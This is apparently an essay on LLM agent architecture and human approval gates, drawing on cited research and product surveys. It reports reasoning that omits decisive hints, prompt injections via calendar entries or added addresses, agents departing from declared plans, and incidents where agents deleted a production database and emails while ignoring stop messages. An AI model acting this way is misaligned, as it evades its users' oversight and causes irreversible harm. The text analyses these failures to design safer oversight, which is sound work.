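Some designers want the program to make more of the decision. *Structured Cognitive Loop for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents* (Kim, 2025) separates an agent into a model that proposes actions, a memory outside the model, and a controller written in code. The model must put each proposal in a fixed form that names an action, its arguments and the facts in memory that support it. The controller checks whether the preconditions hold and whether the agent has already made the same call. It can then approve the proposal, postpone it or return it with a question. The program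 stores the result of each action in memory, so the model doesn't have to find it again in a long prompt.

Kim compared the Structured Cognitive Loop with ReAct and three related designs, using the same model and tools throughout. Each agent attempted 360 episodes, 120 for each of three kinds of task. In the first, the agent chose a travel destination by applying temperature rules. In the second, it drafted and revised an email, then sent it only if the recipient was in a contact list. In the third, it generated an image only if a condition held.

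The Structured Cognitive Loop succeeded in 86.3% of episodes, compared with 70.5% to 76.8% for the other designs. It made 0.47 redundant tool calls per episode, compared with 0.96 for ReAct, and 1.2 unsupported statements per 100 tool calls, compared with 4.8 for ReAct. In the travel task, one ReAct run queried Miami's temperature twice, misread the earlier result and chose New York.

Kim also repeated the travel task with parts of the design removed. Success was 80.1% without the external memory and 78.6% without the controller, and removing both brought it close to that of the other designs. Removing the controller brought back some premature actions, which is the most direct evidence here that a check in code prevents mistakes. But Kim reports the full system's success only as an average over all three tasks, so it is unclear how much each removal reduced success on the travel task.

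Kim generated the 360 episodes per agent from only 36 templates, so they weren't independent. Chance would rarely produce a gap of nearly ten points in that many independent episodes, but it is harder to rule out here. Kim also doesn't name the model and tried a second one only briefly. The Structured Cognitive Loop's model was also instructed to support its proposals with evidence, and Kim credits these instructions with part of the fall in unsupported statements. The experiment therefore tests the memory, controller and prompt together, on simple tasks whose conditions a programmer can state exactly.

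Kim's walkthrough of the design shows what such a controller can miss. The user asks the agent to check San Francisco and Miami and book a flight to Miami if both are hot, or to the hot one if only one is. If neither is hot, it should send an email about staying at home. "Otherwise", it should draw the weather for the warmer city. Only Miami is hot, so the agent books the flight. It then also draws the weather, which the controller approves as an optional extra. But the first three conditions cover every case, so the instruction never called for a drawing. The controller checked that the action was possible and not a repetition, but didn't check that the user had asked for it. The drawing is harmless, but the same checks could approve a more harmful action, such as sending an unwanted email.

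### Is explicit selection safer?

The designs differ in where the options come from and in what makes the final choice:

| Design | Options the program can compare | How it evaluates them | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | Every skill on a fixed list | Model probability × chance of success | Highest score |
| ReAct | One action | No separate stage | The model's only proposal |
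| Tree of Thoughts | Several thoughts at each step | The model scores or compares them | Search written in code |
| Lyfe Agents | One option at a time | No separate stage | The model picks, then code decides when to stop |
| Reasoning model with tools | Usually one tool call | Inside the model's reasoning | The model's generation |
| Structured Cognitive Loop | One or a few proposals | Code checks facts and repetition | The controller's approval |

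Explicit selection makes an agent's choices easier to examine. SayCan's program has two numbers for every skill, the model's rating of its relevance and the robot's estimated chance of success, so an engineer can see which one led the robot to pass over a skill. Tree of Thoughts keeps the alternatives and their scores. Kim's log records which facts the model cited for each proposal and what the controller did with the proposal, so a failure is easier to locate.

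But a visible score can still be wrong. In Tree of Thoughts, the same model proposes and judges the thoughts, so a misunderstanding can affect both the thoughts and their scores. If the assistant has the wrong Thursday meeting in mind, it may choose the best of eleven, two and four o'clock and still move the wrong meeting. Sumers and colleagues list overconfidence and hallucinations in self-evaluation among the obstacles to more complex decision procedures. People can read code that makes the choice, but such code often breaks in situations its designer didn't foresee, so Sumers and colleagues recommend using it sparingly, for general methods such as tree search.

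The evidence that explicit selection improves performance is also mixed. It is strong for GPT-4 on the Game of 24, but GPT-4 had little training in searching on its own, so the advantage is probably smaller for newer reasoning models. Choosing more often did not help Lyfe Agents in the murder mystery, and the Structured Cognitive Loop's advantage was moderate.

These experiments provide much less evidence about safety because they mainly measured whether agents completed tasks. None measured how often an agent did something harmful. Kim's conditional email task comes closest, but Kim doesn't separately report how often agents sent emails wrongly.

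SayCan's proposal stage provides one clear safety property, which is that the robot can't perform a skill that isn't on its list, whatever the model outputs. An agent with tools has a similar limit, since it can call only the functions that its harness provides. However, many of those functions accept free text, which allows a wider range of mistakes than a robot can make if it can only fetch sponges and cans. For example, an agent with a single function for sending email can send anything to anyone unless the harness also restricts the arguments.

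### Does written reasoning show the cause of a choice?

A reviewer who can't see scores or rejected options might rely on the model's written reasoning instead. This is sensible only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning it reflects what led to the choice. There is some reason to expect this, since each token depends on the text before it and the written reasoning can therefore influence the next action. But the rest of the prompt also influences that action, and the written reasoning may leave out some of what affected the choice.

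In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In most cases, then, someone reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it.

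These were older models answering exam-style questions, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. On tasks that need many steps, models may also have to do more of their reasoning in the text. Still, the result shows that a plausible explanation can leave out a decisive influence. For example, an office assistant might read a prompt injection in a calendar entry, then explain why an outside consultant should receive the guest list without mentioning the line that suggested it.

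Requiring the model to cite evidence only partly solves this. In the Structured Cognitive Loop, the controller can confirm that Miami's temperature is 82°F, but not that the temperature was the reason for the proposal. SayCan's scores do determine the action, because the program selects the skill with the highest score, but they don't explain why the language model preferred one skill to another.

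A better way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the agent again, as Chen and colleagues did with their hints. An engineer could delete the suspected calendar line and see whether the assistant still chose the same recipient. Because the model samples its output, a single pair of runs is weak evidence. If the consultant was among the recipients in 18 of 20 runs with the line and in 1 of 20 without it, the line would be the likely cause, regardless of whether it appeared in the model's reasoning. These runs would need a simulated email service so that no real emails were sent.

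Few users could do this before approving an ordinary email, but they can check the tool call itself. Its arguments contain the actual recipients and message, which the harness will use regardless of how the model arrived at them.

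## How does a chosen goal become messages and other external actions?

Moving a meeting and telling four people about it takes around nine steps, and the agent has to keep the same goal throughout. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people stick to a goal through *intentions*, which he considered distinct from beliefs and desires. Someone who intends to do something has committed to it, and the commitment shapes what they think about next.

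Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents implement this account in software. Their beliefs are information about the world, which may be out of date, and their desires are objectives, which may conflict. An intention is a goal that the agent has committed to, together with the course of action it has chosen so far. For example, the office assistant might believe that the budget meeting is on Thursday at ten. Its objectives might be to move the meeting to Friday and to keep Friday free, and its intention might be to hold the meeting on Friday at eleven.

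*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) explains that a program should store its intentions so that it can keep to its current choice most of the time and reconsider it occasionally. Classical decision theory instead requires an agent to choose again whenever the world changes, but choosing takes time, and the world may change again meanwhile. An ordinary program has the opposite problem, because it runs to the end once it has started, even if its objective has become impossible.

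### Partial plans and commitment

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) show how a plan reduces how much more thinking an agent has to do. In their example, a person who plans to attend a meeting can concentrate on how to get there, ignore anything that would make them miss it, and arrange the rest of the day around it.

They also argue that plans should be partial, because details settled far in advance often turn out to be wrong. Someone can decide to buy a book before deciding how to pay for it, as long as they decide by the time they reach the till. Likewise, the assistant can commit to Friday before choosing an hour, and choose the hour before wording the message.

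Rao and Georgeff describe a practical system that fills in plans this way. It has a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a precondition, and a body of actions and smaller goals. An intention is a stack of these plans. For the meeting, "move the meeting" is at the bottom, "notify the attendees" above it, and "email Ana" at the top. In each cycle, the agent collects its options, adopts some of them, carries out an action if one is due, and takes in new events. It then drops any intentions it has achieved or that have become impossible.

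The conditions for dropping an intention make a large difference to how an agent behaves. Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A blindly committed agent disregards any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitment. It would keep inviting people to a Friday meeting after learning that the office was closed.
- A single-minded agent gives up when its beliefs change, so it would stop once it believed that a Friday meeting was impossible.
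- An open-minded agent also gives up when its desires change, for example because the user now prefers Thursday.

Their example of single-minded commitment comes from OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. Once its sequencing agent had calculated a landing order, it kept that order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one could arrive on time. It didn't recalculate when the wind changed if every aircraft could still meet its slot.

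Commitment also makes an agent more predictable to the people around it. If the assistant has told four people to come at eleven and then finds that two o'clock would be slightly better, changing the time would inconvenience them more than it would help. But if one of them can't come on Friday at all, keeping to the plan defeats its purpose.

Bratman and colleagues use a filter that discards options incompatible with the agent's current plans, and an override that makes the agent reconsider those plans when certain events occur. If the override is too sensitive, the agent constantly rethinks plans it then keeps, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses changes that matter. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) found filtering useful in a simulated world that changed while the agent worked.

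Few language agents store intentions this explicitly. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, concludes that learned representations of intention remain mostly implicit and lack transparency. In a simple language agent, the intention may be just a sentence in the prompt, and no code checks whether it still makes sense. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that the surrounding program check when a proposed goal becomes an intention, monitor whether conditions still support it, and apply a policy for when the agent plans again.

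### Planning first or choosing step by step

In a *plan-first* design, the model writes a list of steps before the agent carries out any of them. In a *step-by-step* design such as ReAct, the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Planning once takes less computation than reasoning before every action, and independent steps can run at the same time. However, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an early failure can invalidate the rest of the plan. It describes step-by-step agents as adaptable but short-sighted. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) notes that they can also get stuck repeating a failed call.

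Suppose a colleague books the user for Friday at eleven after the assistant reads the calendar but before it moves the meeting to that time. A plan-first agent with no further checks moves the meeting and double-books the user. A step-by-step agent can avoid this, but only if something makes it look at the calendar again. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that ReAct keeps track of the world only implicitly, through the text it has accumulated. If that text includes "eleven is free", the agent may rely on it even after the slot is taken.

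Many designs combine the two approaches. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a planner that breaks a task into subtasks and gives each one to a ReAct-style agent. The assistant could plan to find an hour, move the entry and notify everyone, then work out the details of each step when it reached that step.

An agent may not follow the plan it writes. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three language models on four sets of tasks. Each model wrote a plan, then worked on the task in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, ignoring extra actions in between. On three sets of tasks, covering household simulations, websites and programming, the models followed their plans in 12% to 45% of runs. On the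 fourth, which also involved websites, they did so in 42% to 68%.

The models were less likely to follow longer plans. On one set of website tasks, Qwen3.6 followed 31.5% of its plans with four or five steps but only 4.2% of those with more than ten. Some of these departures may have been sensible reactions to new information, and the models weren't the largest available. But a person who approves a plan still can't assume they have approved the actions that follow.

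Oota and colleagues then had code enforce the structure of the plan. Success rose from the ReAct loop's 48% to 92% on the household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on the programming tasks. The household result is a poor guide to office work because the best method for the household tasks was to carry out several complete plans separately and keep the most promising result, which an assistant can't do with real emails. The models also couldn't reliably choose which type of plan suited a task.

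How often to plan is a separate question. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model plan at every step, at fixed intervals or never in two simulated environments, one of them a survival game similar to Minecraft. They report in *Learning When to Plan* that an intermediate frequency worked best in both. In their framework, an agent should make a new plan only when the expected improvement exceeds this cost:

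cost of planning = computation + delay + instability

They model instability as k × f × (1 − Q), where k is a constant, f is how often the agent replans, and Q is the average quality of its plans, which I assume ranges from 0 to 1.

At the same frequency, plans with a quality of 0.5 would then cause five times as much instability as plans with a quality of 0.9. A plan also becomes less useful as circumstances change, so the case for replanning grows with time and after surprises. The simulated environments paused while the model was thinking, so delay did almost no harm there, but a shared calendar can change while the model is thinking.

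### The meeting, step by step

The table shows what the assistant does from the user's request to the attendees' replies. The function names are simplified, and steps that only read data count as internal.

| Step | Tool call | Internal or external | Can it be undone? | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the calendar | `list_events(days="Thu, Fri")` | Internal | Nothing to undo | The budget meeting on Thursday at ten, its four attendees, and Friday's entries |
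| 2. Find a free hour | None | Internal | Nothing to undo | Nothing; the model settles on eleven |
| 3. Draft the message | None | Internal | Yes, by discarding the draft | Nothing; the draft stays in working memory |
| 4. Move the entry | `update_event(id="budget", start="Fri 11:00", notify=false)` | External | Yes, by moving it back | Confirmation of the new time |
| 5–8. Send four emails | `send_email(to="Ana", text=draft)`, then the same for Ben, Chloe and Dev | External | No | A message number or an error for each email |
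| 9. Read the replies | `read_replies(subject="Budget meeting")` | Internal | Nothing to undo | Three acceptances, and a note that Dev is away on Friday |

A reasoning model may carry out steps 2 and 3 in the same generation that ends with the call in step 4.

Small details of a function can change which column a step belongs in. Some calendar services email every attendee when an entry moves, so without `notify=false`, step 4 could itself send four irreversible messages. If the assistant saves its draft in the user's mail account, step 3 becomes an external action, though an easily reversible one. Reading replies may mark them as read, which could lead the user to overlook them.

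The results also contain less information than they might seem to. A message number usually means that the mail service has accepted an email, not that anyone has received it. In step 1, the assistant read only the user's calendar, so it could not learn of Dev's absence until he replied. If it had checked all five calendars at the start, it would probably have chosen a different day or hour before anyone had received a message.

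### Partial failures and duplicate messages

Suppose the harness crashes after emailing Ana and Ben. The entry has moved, but Chloe and Dev have heard nothing. Because the model is stateless, the restarted agent has only what the harness saved. If the harness saved only the original request, the agent may look for Thursday's meeting again, find a different one now that the budget meeting has moved, and move that to Friday as well.

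As a precaution, the harness usually records each step in permanent storage before and after it runs, so that the restarted agent can continue with Chloe. But if the crash came just after the mail service accepted Chloe's message, the record would show an attempt with no result. The agent couldn't tell whether the message had been sent, so sending it again might give her two copies, and not sending it might leave her with none. A slow network creates the same uncertainty without a crash, because a call can time out even though the service has completed it.

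Retries by the harness and the model can also multiply. If the harness tries each call up to three times and the model makes the call again after an error, Chloe could receive six copies.

A *request identifier* removes this problem when the receiving service supports it. The harness attaches a unique label to the request, such as "budget-move-Chloe", and the service records the labels it has handled. If the same label arrives again, the service returns the earlier result without sending another email. The harness has to create the label once and reuse it for every attempt, because if the model generates a new label each time, the service will treat each retry as a new message. Ordinary email doesn't reliably offer this protection, so the harness may need to search the sent folder before trying again.

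Some actions are harmless to repeat because of how the designer defined them. Setting the meeting to Friday at eleven has the same result whether it is done once or twice. But a function that moves a meeting one day later would move a Thursday meeting to Saturday if it ran twice.

The agent can guard against a stale plan by checking its assumptions again immediately before acting. Many services let a program specify that an update should go through only if the entry has not changed since the program last read it. That check would catch a colleague editing the budget meeting, but not a colleague booking something else at eleven, so the assistant also needs to reread Friday's entries. Rechecking matters even more if the agent has been waiting for a person's approval, which may arrive hours after the first check.

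None of these measures helps if the assistant chose the wrong Thursday meeting in step 1. Every call succeeds and the request identifiers work, but the message goes to the wrong four people. Later checks are unlikely to find the error if they compare each step only with the steps before it. The assistant has to compare the plan with the user's original words, or ask which meeting the user meant, before it changes anything.

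The order of the steps limits the damage from the errors that remain. If the assistant prepares all four drafts first, it can catch a problem with one of them before sending any emails. It should also move the calendar entry before sending the emails, so that if the move fails, the four attendees haven't been told about a change that didn't happen. A single email to all four would also remove the risk of stopping halfway through the list, though delivery to one of them could still fail.

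### Agents that keep running

The replies in step 9 may take a day to arrive, but a simple agent stops once it has answered the user. If it finishes with "I'll let you know when everyone has replied", it can't keep that promise unless it has also scheduled a later check. *Empty Commitments* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether an agent that makes such a promise has also made a tool call that would enable it to follow through. The benchmark uses simulated tools and single exchanges, and it doesn't compare the call's arguments with the promise, so a reminder set for the wrong week would pass.

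A *persistent agent* continues to work across tasks and can start some of them itself. Dou and colleagues distinguish *episodic tasks*, which produce a particular result for the user, from *lifecycle tasks*, which maintain something that later tasks depend on. Moving one meeting is an episodic task, while correcting the assistant's record of which days the user works is a lifecycle task. The user or the agent can start either kind. For example, an agent starts an episodic task when it notices that next month's budget meeting falls on a public holiday and moves it without being asked.

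This changes what an intention has to contain. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which sets out a theory of such agents, an intention consists of a condition to bring about or maintain, a priority, the circumstances in which it stays in force, those in which it ends, and the kinds of behaviour it permits. An intention can stay inactive for months until something triggers it. For example, the assistant might have a standing intention to keep the budget meeting off public holidays for as long as the user chairs it, with permission to draft messages but not send them.

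Without a condition for ending it, the intention could outlast its purpose. If the user handed the meeting over to Chloe in June, the assistant would still move it in December, even though the user was no longer in charge of it. Dou and colleagues warn that context can become outdated between tasks, and that an agent that takes in information only during a task won't notice until the next one goes wrong. They propose that the agent also monitor its surroundings between tasks, but add that noticing a change doesn't settle whether the agent has the authority to respond.

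Mistakes are also harder to catch when the agent starts the task, because the user has no recent request to compare its actions with and may not know that anything is happening. A user who asks for a meeting to be moved, by contrast, expects certain messages to go out and may notice if the wrong ones do. A lifecycle task can also store a mistake that affects many later tasks, for example if the assistant concludes from one declined invitation that Dev never works on Fridays. Similarly, a single failure doesn't show that a procedure is obsolete, but repeated failures after a software change might (Dou et al.).

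## Where in the loop can a person approve?

If an assistant picks the wrong Thursday meeting, the user has several chances to notice, from when the assistant restates the request to when the emails are ready to send. Refusing early can prevent any action from being taken, but at that point the user sees only a general description. Later, the user sees exact names and times, but some actions may already have taken effect.

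Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 pause for approval while the agent is working. Most of the 15 request approval for single commands or tool calls, but a person could also approve at other points in the loop.

### The goal

Once it has read the calendar, the assistant can restate the job as a question, such as "Move the budget meeting from Thursday at ten to Friday, and tell Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev?" A mix-up about which meeting to move is easiest to fix at this point, because nothing has changed yet and the user still remembers what they meant. Wang and colleagues recommend that agents look for ambiguities before they start, partly to avoid interrupting people later. They cite research in which letting the agent ask questions improved success on programming tasks by up to 74%.

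A person who approves only a goal doesn't check the timing or wording of the agent's actions, or any mistakes it makes later. The approval can also authorise more than the user intended. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which lets whoever wrote the file control the agent.

A persistent agent that starts a task itself has no user request to restate, so the user would have to approve its standing intention in advance, including what the agent may do without asking again.

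### The written reasoning

AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2022 that people should read what agents write while they reason. A tool call shows only what the agent is about to do, but the reasoning may also show why. For example, an email sending the guest list to an outside consultant could be routine, but if the reasoning includes "the calendar entry tells assistants to forward the guest list", the reviewer has a reason to refuse. Developers can also find mistakes in the reasoning before they lead to a bad action, and correct the agent's instructions. Reading the reasoning takes no special equipment, and it reduces performance only slightly because the model would have written most of the text anyway.

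A person can first stop a reasoning model when it requests a tool call, but refusing the call still prevents everything the call would have done. In a design such as Tree of Thoughts, where code runs between thoughts, a person could stop the search earlier.

The reasoning may omit what influenced the choice, as the experiments with hints showed, and some providers supply only a summary. But even complete and accurate reasoning would be too long for people to read routinely. One 2023 guess was that an agent approaching human ability would produce hundreds to millions of prompts and responses for a single useful plan. At 200 words per response and 240 words a minute, 300 responses would take just over four hours to read. A million would take nearly seven years of full-time work. Reasoning models now do much of this work in fewer, longer generations, which probably doesn't reduce the reading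 much.

Even for a small job like moving a meeting, an assistant might write 2,000 words of reasoning. Reading them takes about eight minutes, which is longer than moving the meeting by hand. A common proposal is to have other models read all the reasoning and pass suspicious passages to a person, who then depends on what those models select. Without such models, it makes most sense for a person to read the reasoning before a few high-stakes actions, or afterwards to investigate a failure.

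### The plan

A plan is short enough to read in a minute. The plan for the meeting might be to find a free hour on Friday, move the entry, email the four attendees and report their replies. Devin, a programming agent, asks users to approve a plan before it starts work. ACE, a research design, replaces approval prompts at each step with a single decision about an abstract plan.

The user makes one decision instead of several, while still thinking about the task and before anything external has happened. The user can also see how the steps fit together. For example, the plan above doesn't include checking whether the attendees are free on Friday. Someone who approved each call separately could easily overlook that, because no prompt appears for a missing step.

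Plan approval is limited because a plan usually leaves out the arguments of later calls. Bratman and colleagues recommended leaving details open until they are needed, but the user then approves details that nobody has chosen yet. The step "Email the attendees", for example, specifies neither the addresses nor the text. If a prompt injection adds an outside address after the user has approved the plan, the resulting call still looks like the approved step. The agent may also depart from the plan altogether, as the models Oota and colleagues tested often did.

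Designers can reduce this weakness by putting the important values in the plan. The assistant could read the calendar first, then ask the user to approve Friday at eleven and four specific addresses. The harness would compare each later call with those values and ask the user again if one differed. But a plan with more arguments takes longer to read, and approving it is closer to approving all the calls at once.

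When users approve each step instead of a whole plan, they see the exact arguments, chosen in light of the latest results, but they have to make more decisions and may lose sight of the whole. Step approval can also leave a job half finished. If the user approves the emails to Ana and Ben and then spots a mistake in Chloe's copy, Ana and Ben already have the faulty message. For a job like this one, approving a plan with its main values and then the finished message seems better than either method alone. We would need usage data to know whether people read one plan more carefully than five prompts.

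### A single tool call

At a tool call, the reviewer sees the exact function and arguments. A refusal stops that call but not the ones before it.

The arguments may still mean little to the reviewer. A real calendar service often identifies an entry by a long string of random characters, so the harness should also look up and show the title, time and attendees. Wang and colleagues note that technical users can judge a command from its raw text, but that the text typically doesn't help others.

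One call can contain many actions, so approving a programming agent's request to run a script approves everything in the script. Calls that look harmless separately can also cause harm together, as when an agent reads a private document and then sends a web request that includes part of it.

If a person has to approve every call, the prompts add up quickly. According to Wang and colleagues, asking Claude Code to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens, one for each file change, command and request to another service.

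### The finished message

Sending an email is also a tool call, but most users can judge an email without technical knowledge. They see the text and recipients much as the recipients will, and can correct a sentence instead of refusing the whole action. In the meeting example, the emails are the part that can't be undone, so if the user will accept only one interruption, the most valuable place for it is just before the agent sends them.

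If the assistant moves the calendar entry to Friday and the user then rejects the emails about the change, the meeting has moved but the attendees haven't been told. The assistant can avoid this by showing the user the draft emails before it changes anything, then moving the entry and sending the emails once the user approves them.

The user won't catch a mistake that depends on a fact they don't know, such as Dev's absence on Friday. If the company employs two people called Ana, the user may see the right name and miss that the address is wrong. They also may not realize that a group address reaches 200 people. Automatic notices from the calendar service bypass the check completely, because an approval step on the assistant's email function doesn't cover them.

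The equivalent for programming agents is the *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that other people can examine before it is added to the main program. This is Devin's second checkpoint, after the one for its plan. The reviewer sees completed work, but rejecting it leaves the main program unchanged.

### Memory and wider permissions

Some approvals affect many later actions. Suppose the assistant hastily concludes that Dev never works on Fridays and asks to save this to its memory. Refusing would keep the mistake out, but the user sees only one plausible sentence, may not know whether it is true, and isn't told when the assistant will use it. The assistant could reasonably ask before saving changes to contact details or new instructions, such as to copy a certain address on every invitation, but save ordinary notes without asking.

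A request for wider permissions is similar. The assistant might ask to read the attendees' calendars, which would have revealed Dev's absence, or to send email without asking each time. The user sees the scope of the permission but not the actions it will later allow. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, asks for approval when an operation would go outside its sandbox, and Google's Gemini CLI has a similar prompt.

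Wang and colleagues found that permissions tend to grow during a session. Users click "always allow", few products make it easy to narrow the permission again, and users rarely narrow it even when they can. In July 2025, Replit's programming agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that let the agent change live data during a development task. Making permissions expire at the end of each task would limit their growth, but the agent would have to ask again next time.

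### Review after the fact

The reviewer can also wait until the agent has finished. The harness can then show what happened, including errors and replies, and the reviewer can check many actions together at a convenient time. This can reveal patterns that a single approval prompt would not, such as an assistant that keeps moving the same colleague's meetings.

A person can't prevent the action at this stage, so the protection depends on undo. To undo a calendar change, the harness must have saved the old values before making it. It should also check whether anyone has edited the entry since, because restoring the old version would erase their edits. Undo becomes less useful as people act on the change. Restoring the meeting's original time may be easy an hour after the change, but by the next day, Chloe may have booked a train to fit the new time.

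Some mail services offer an "undo send" button, which works by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it. The user can stop the email only during that delay.

The table applies all of these places to the meeting, assuming separate emails to the four attendees.

| Place | What the user sees | What a refusal prevents | What can get past | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The meeting, the new day and the attendees | The whole job | A bad hour, wrong addresses, poor wording | 1 |
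| Written reasoning | The text before each tool call | That call and later ones | Influences the text omits; anything the user skims | Up to 7 |
| Plan | The list of steps | The whole job | Arguments chosen later; departures from the plan | 1 |
| Single tool call | The function and its arguments | That call | Missing steps; side effects | 5 for external calls only, 7 for all calls |
| Finished message | The text and recipients | The emails | Facts the user doesn't know; automatic calendar notices | 1 if shown together, 4 if separate |
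| Memory or permissions | A sentence to store or a scope to grant | Later uses of it | Consequences in future tasks | 0 normally, 1 per request |
| After the fact | A record of what happened | Nothing, but the user can move the entry back | All four emails | 0 during the job, 1 report afterwards |

### Consent and veto

The point at which a person reviews an action doesn't determine what happens if they don't respond. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation that make this distinction in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of how operators remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms.

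At level 1, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers options, recommends one or selects one, but the person still decides whether to act on it. The next two levels are the most important for approval:

- **Level 5:** the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- **Level 6:** the computer selects an action, tells the person in time to stop it, and carries it out unless they do.

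At levels 7 to 9, the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ only in what it tells the person afterwards. At level 7 it always tells them what it did, at level 8 it tells them only what they ask about, and at level 9 it tells them only what it decides they should know. At level 10, it also decides whether to do the job at all.

Suppose the assistant asks about the four emails while the user is on a three-hour flight. At level 5, the emails wait, and the attendees may hear about the change too late to rearrange their Friday. At level 6, with a ten-minute limit, the emails go out before the user sees them. The same happens if the notification is lost, so a technical failure blocks the action at level 5 and lets it through at level 6.

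The earlier reviewer approves 10 out of 40 harmful proposals. If the same reviewer instead has to veto actions, and sees only 70% of the notifications in time, 12 of the 40 harmful actions go ahead unseen. If the reviewer misses a quarter of the other 28, another 7 go ahead. The total is 19, almost twice as many, even though the reviewer's judgement hasn't changed.

A veto is therefore better suited to actions that are easy to reverse, or where delay does more harm than a mistake. The assistant could move the calendar entry after a short pause but wait for consent before sending the emails. It would then be at level 6 for the calendar change and level 5 for the emails, so a single level describes the whole agent poorly. Designers should also check what happens when a prompt times out. If the action goes ahead without an answer, the gate is at level 6, even if its button is labelled "Approve".

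### Six dimensions of runtime approval

Wang and colleagues compare how products ask for approval on six dimensions. Most of their examples are programming agents, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Devin, Cursor, Windsurf and two versions of GitHub's Copilot. Manus is a more general agent, ChatGPT Actions connects ChatGPT to outside services, and LangChain and Microsoft Agent Framework are toolkits for building agents. The table shows the products as they were in April 2026.

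| Dimension | Settings and products |
|---|---|
| What the user approves | A single command or call (Claude Code, Manus, ChatGPT Actions); a plan (Devin); changes to files (Claude Code, Devin); wider permissions (Gemini CLI, Codex) |
| How much one approval covers | One command (Cursor, Windsurf, Manus); one tool call (LangChain, ChatGPT Actions); a plan (Devin); a session (Copilot CLI) |
| What triggers the prompt | Every action (Claude Code by default, Gemini CLI in restricted mode); leaving a sandbox (Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode); high estimated risk (Cursor); the agent's low confidence (Microsoft Agent Framework) |
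| How the user can respond | Yes or no (ChatGPT Actions); yes, no or always (Claude Code, Manus); approve, edit or reject (LangChain); approve with comments (Devin) |
| How the product reduces prompts | Remembering "always allow" (Claude Code); approving sandboxed actions automatically (Codex, GitHub Copilot); approving a whole plan (Devin); skipping approval (Cursor's Auto-Run mode) |
| What information the user sees | Almost none (ChatGPT Actions, Manus by default); the raw command (Claude Code); an explanation of the risk (Gemini CLI for wider permissions); a comparison of old and new text (Claude Code, Devin); a summary that expands (GitHub Copilot's agent mode) |

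The dimensions overlap. When a user approves a plan, for example, that also determines how much one approval covers. "Always allow" is a possible response, a way to reduce prompts and a way to make one approval cover more. The classification relies on public documents, and one researcher coded most of it, with spot checks by a second. It is more useful as a list of design choices than as an exact measurement of the products.

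Wang and colleagues found that the prompts with the most information, such as plans and comparisons of old and new text, accompany the less common kinds of approval. The most common kind, approval of a single command, often comes with one line of raw text. They also argue that each widely used way of reducing prompts either lets the agent do more unseen or depends on a correctly configured sandbox.

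LangChain lets the user approve, edit or reject an action. For the four emails, this would suit the user better than a plain yes or no, because they could correct a wrong hour in the text instead of rejecting the email. The approval prompt would need to show the full text and every address. If it only asked "Allow send_email?", the user couldn't tell whether the assistant had the right meeting.

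## How is an approval gate built so that the action waits?

An approval gate needs code in the harness that holds every call to `send_email` until the user answers, since a prompt such as "ask me before you send anything" can't stop the email. With either one, the user usually sees a draft followed by a question, so they may not notice the difference until the model fails to ask.

Many products rely partly on written instructions for safety. Claude Code and Cursor, for example, read files in which users write policies in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues point out that these policies work only if the model follows them, and that a prompt injection can also affect whether it does. Anthropic likewise writes in its Claude Code documentation that instructions "shape what Claude tries to do", while separate permission rules determine what the program allows.

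### Two agents that had instructions to wait

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can manage email, calendars and files. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that she had told it to "confirm before acting" and then watched it quickly delete emails from her inbox. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had first tried it on a small test inbox. Her screenshots show that she sent the agent chat messages ordering it to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). The messages had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

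Yue blames *compaction*, in which a program shortens a long conversation so it still fits into the model's input. She believes the larger inbox triggered it, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. An instruction in the conversation is only text, so the shortened version can omit it. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, and TechCrunch, in a report reposted by AIChief, said it couldn't independently verify the details.

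According to Yue's account, nothing outside the model prevented the deletions. A gate on the delete function would have stopped the first one even if the instruction was missing from the model's input. The gate wouldn't have helped if she had switched it off after the good results on the test inbox. Her stop messages were also unreliable, because a chat message only works if the model reads it and complies. A reliable stop button has to end the program or make the harness refuse all further calls.

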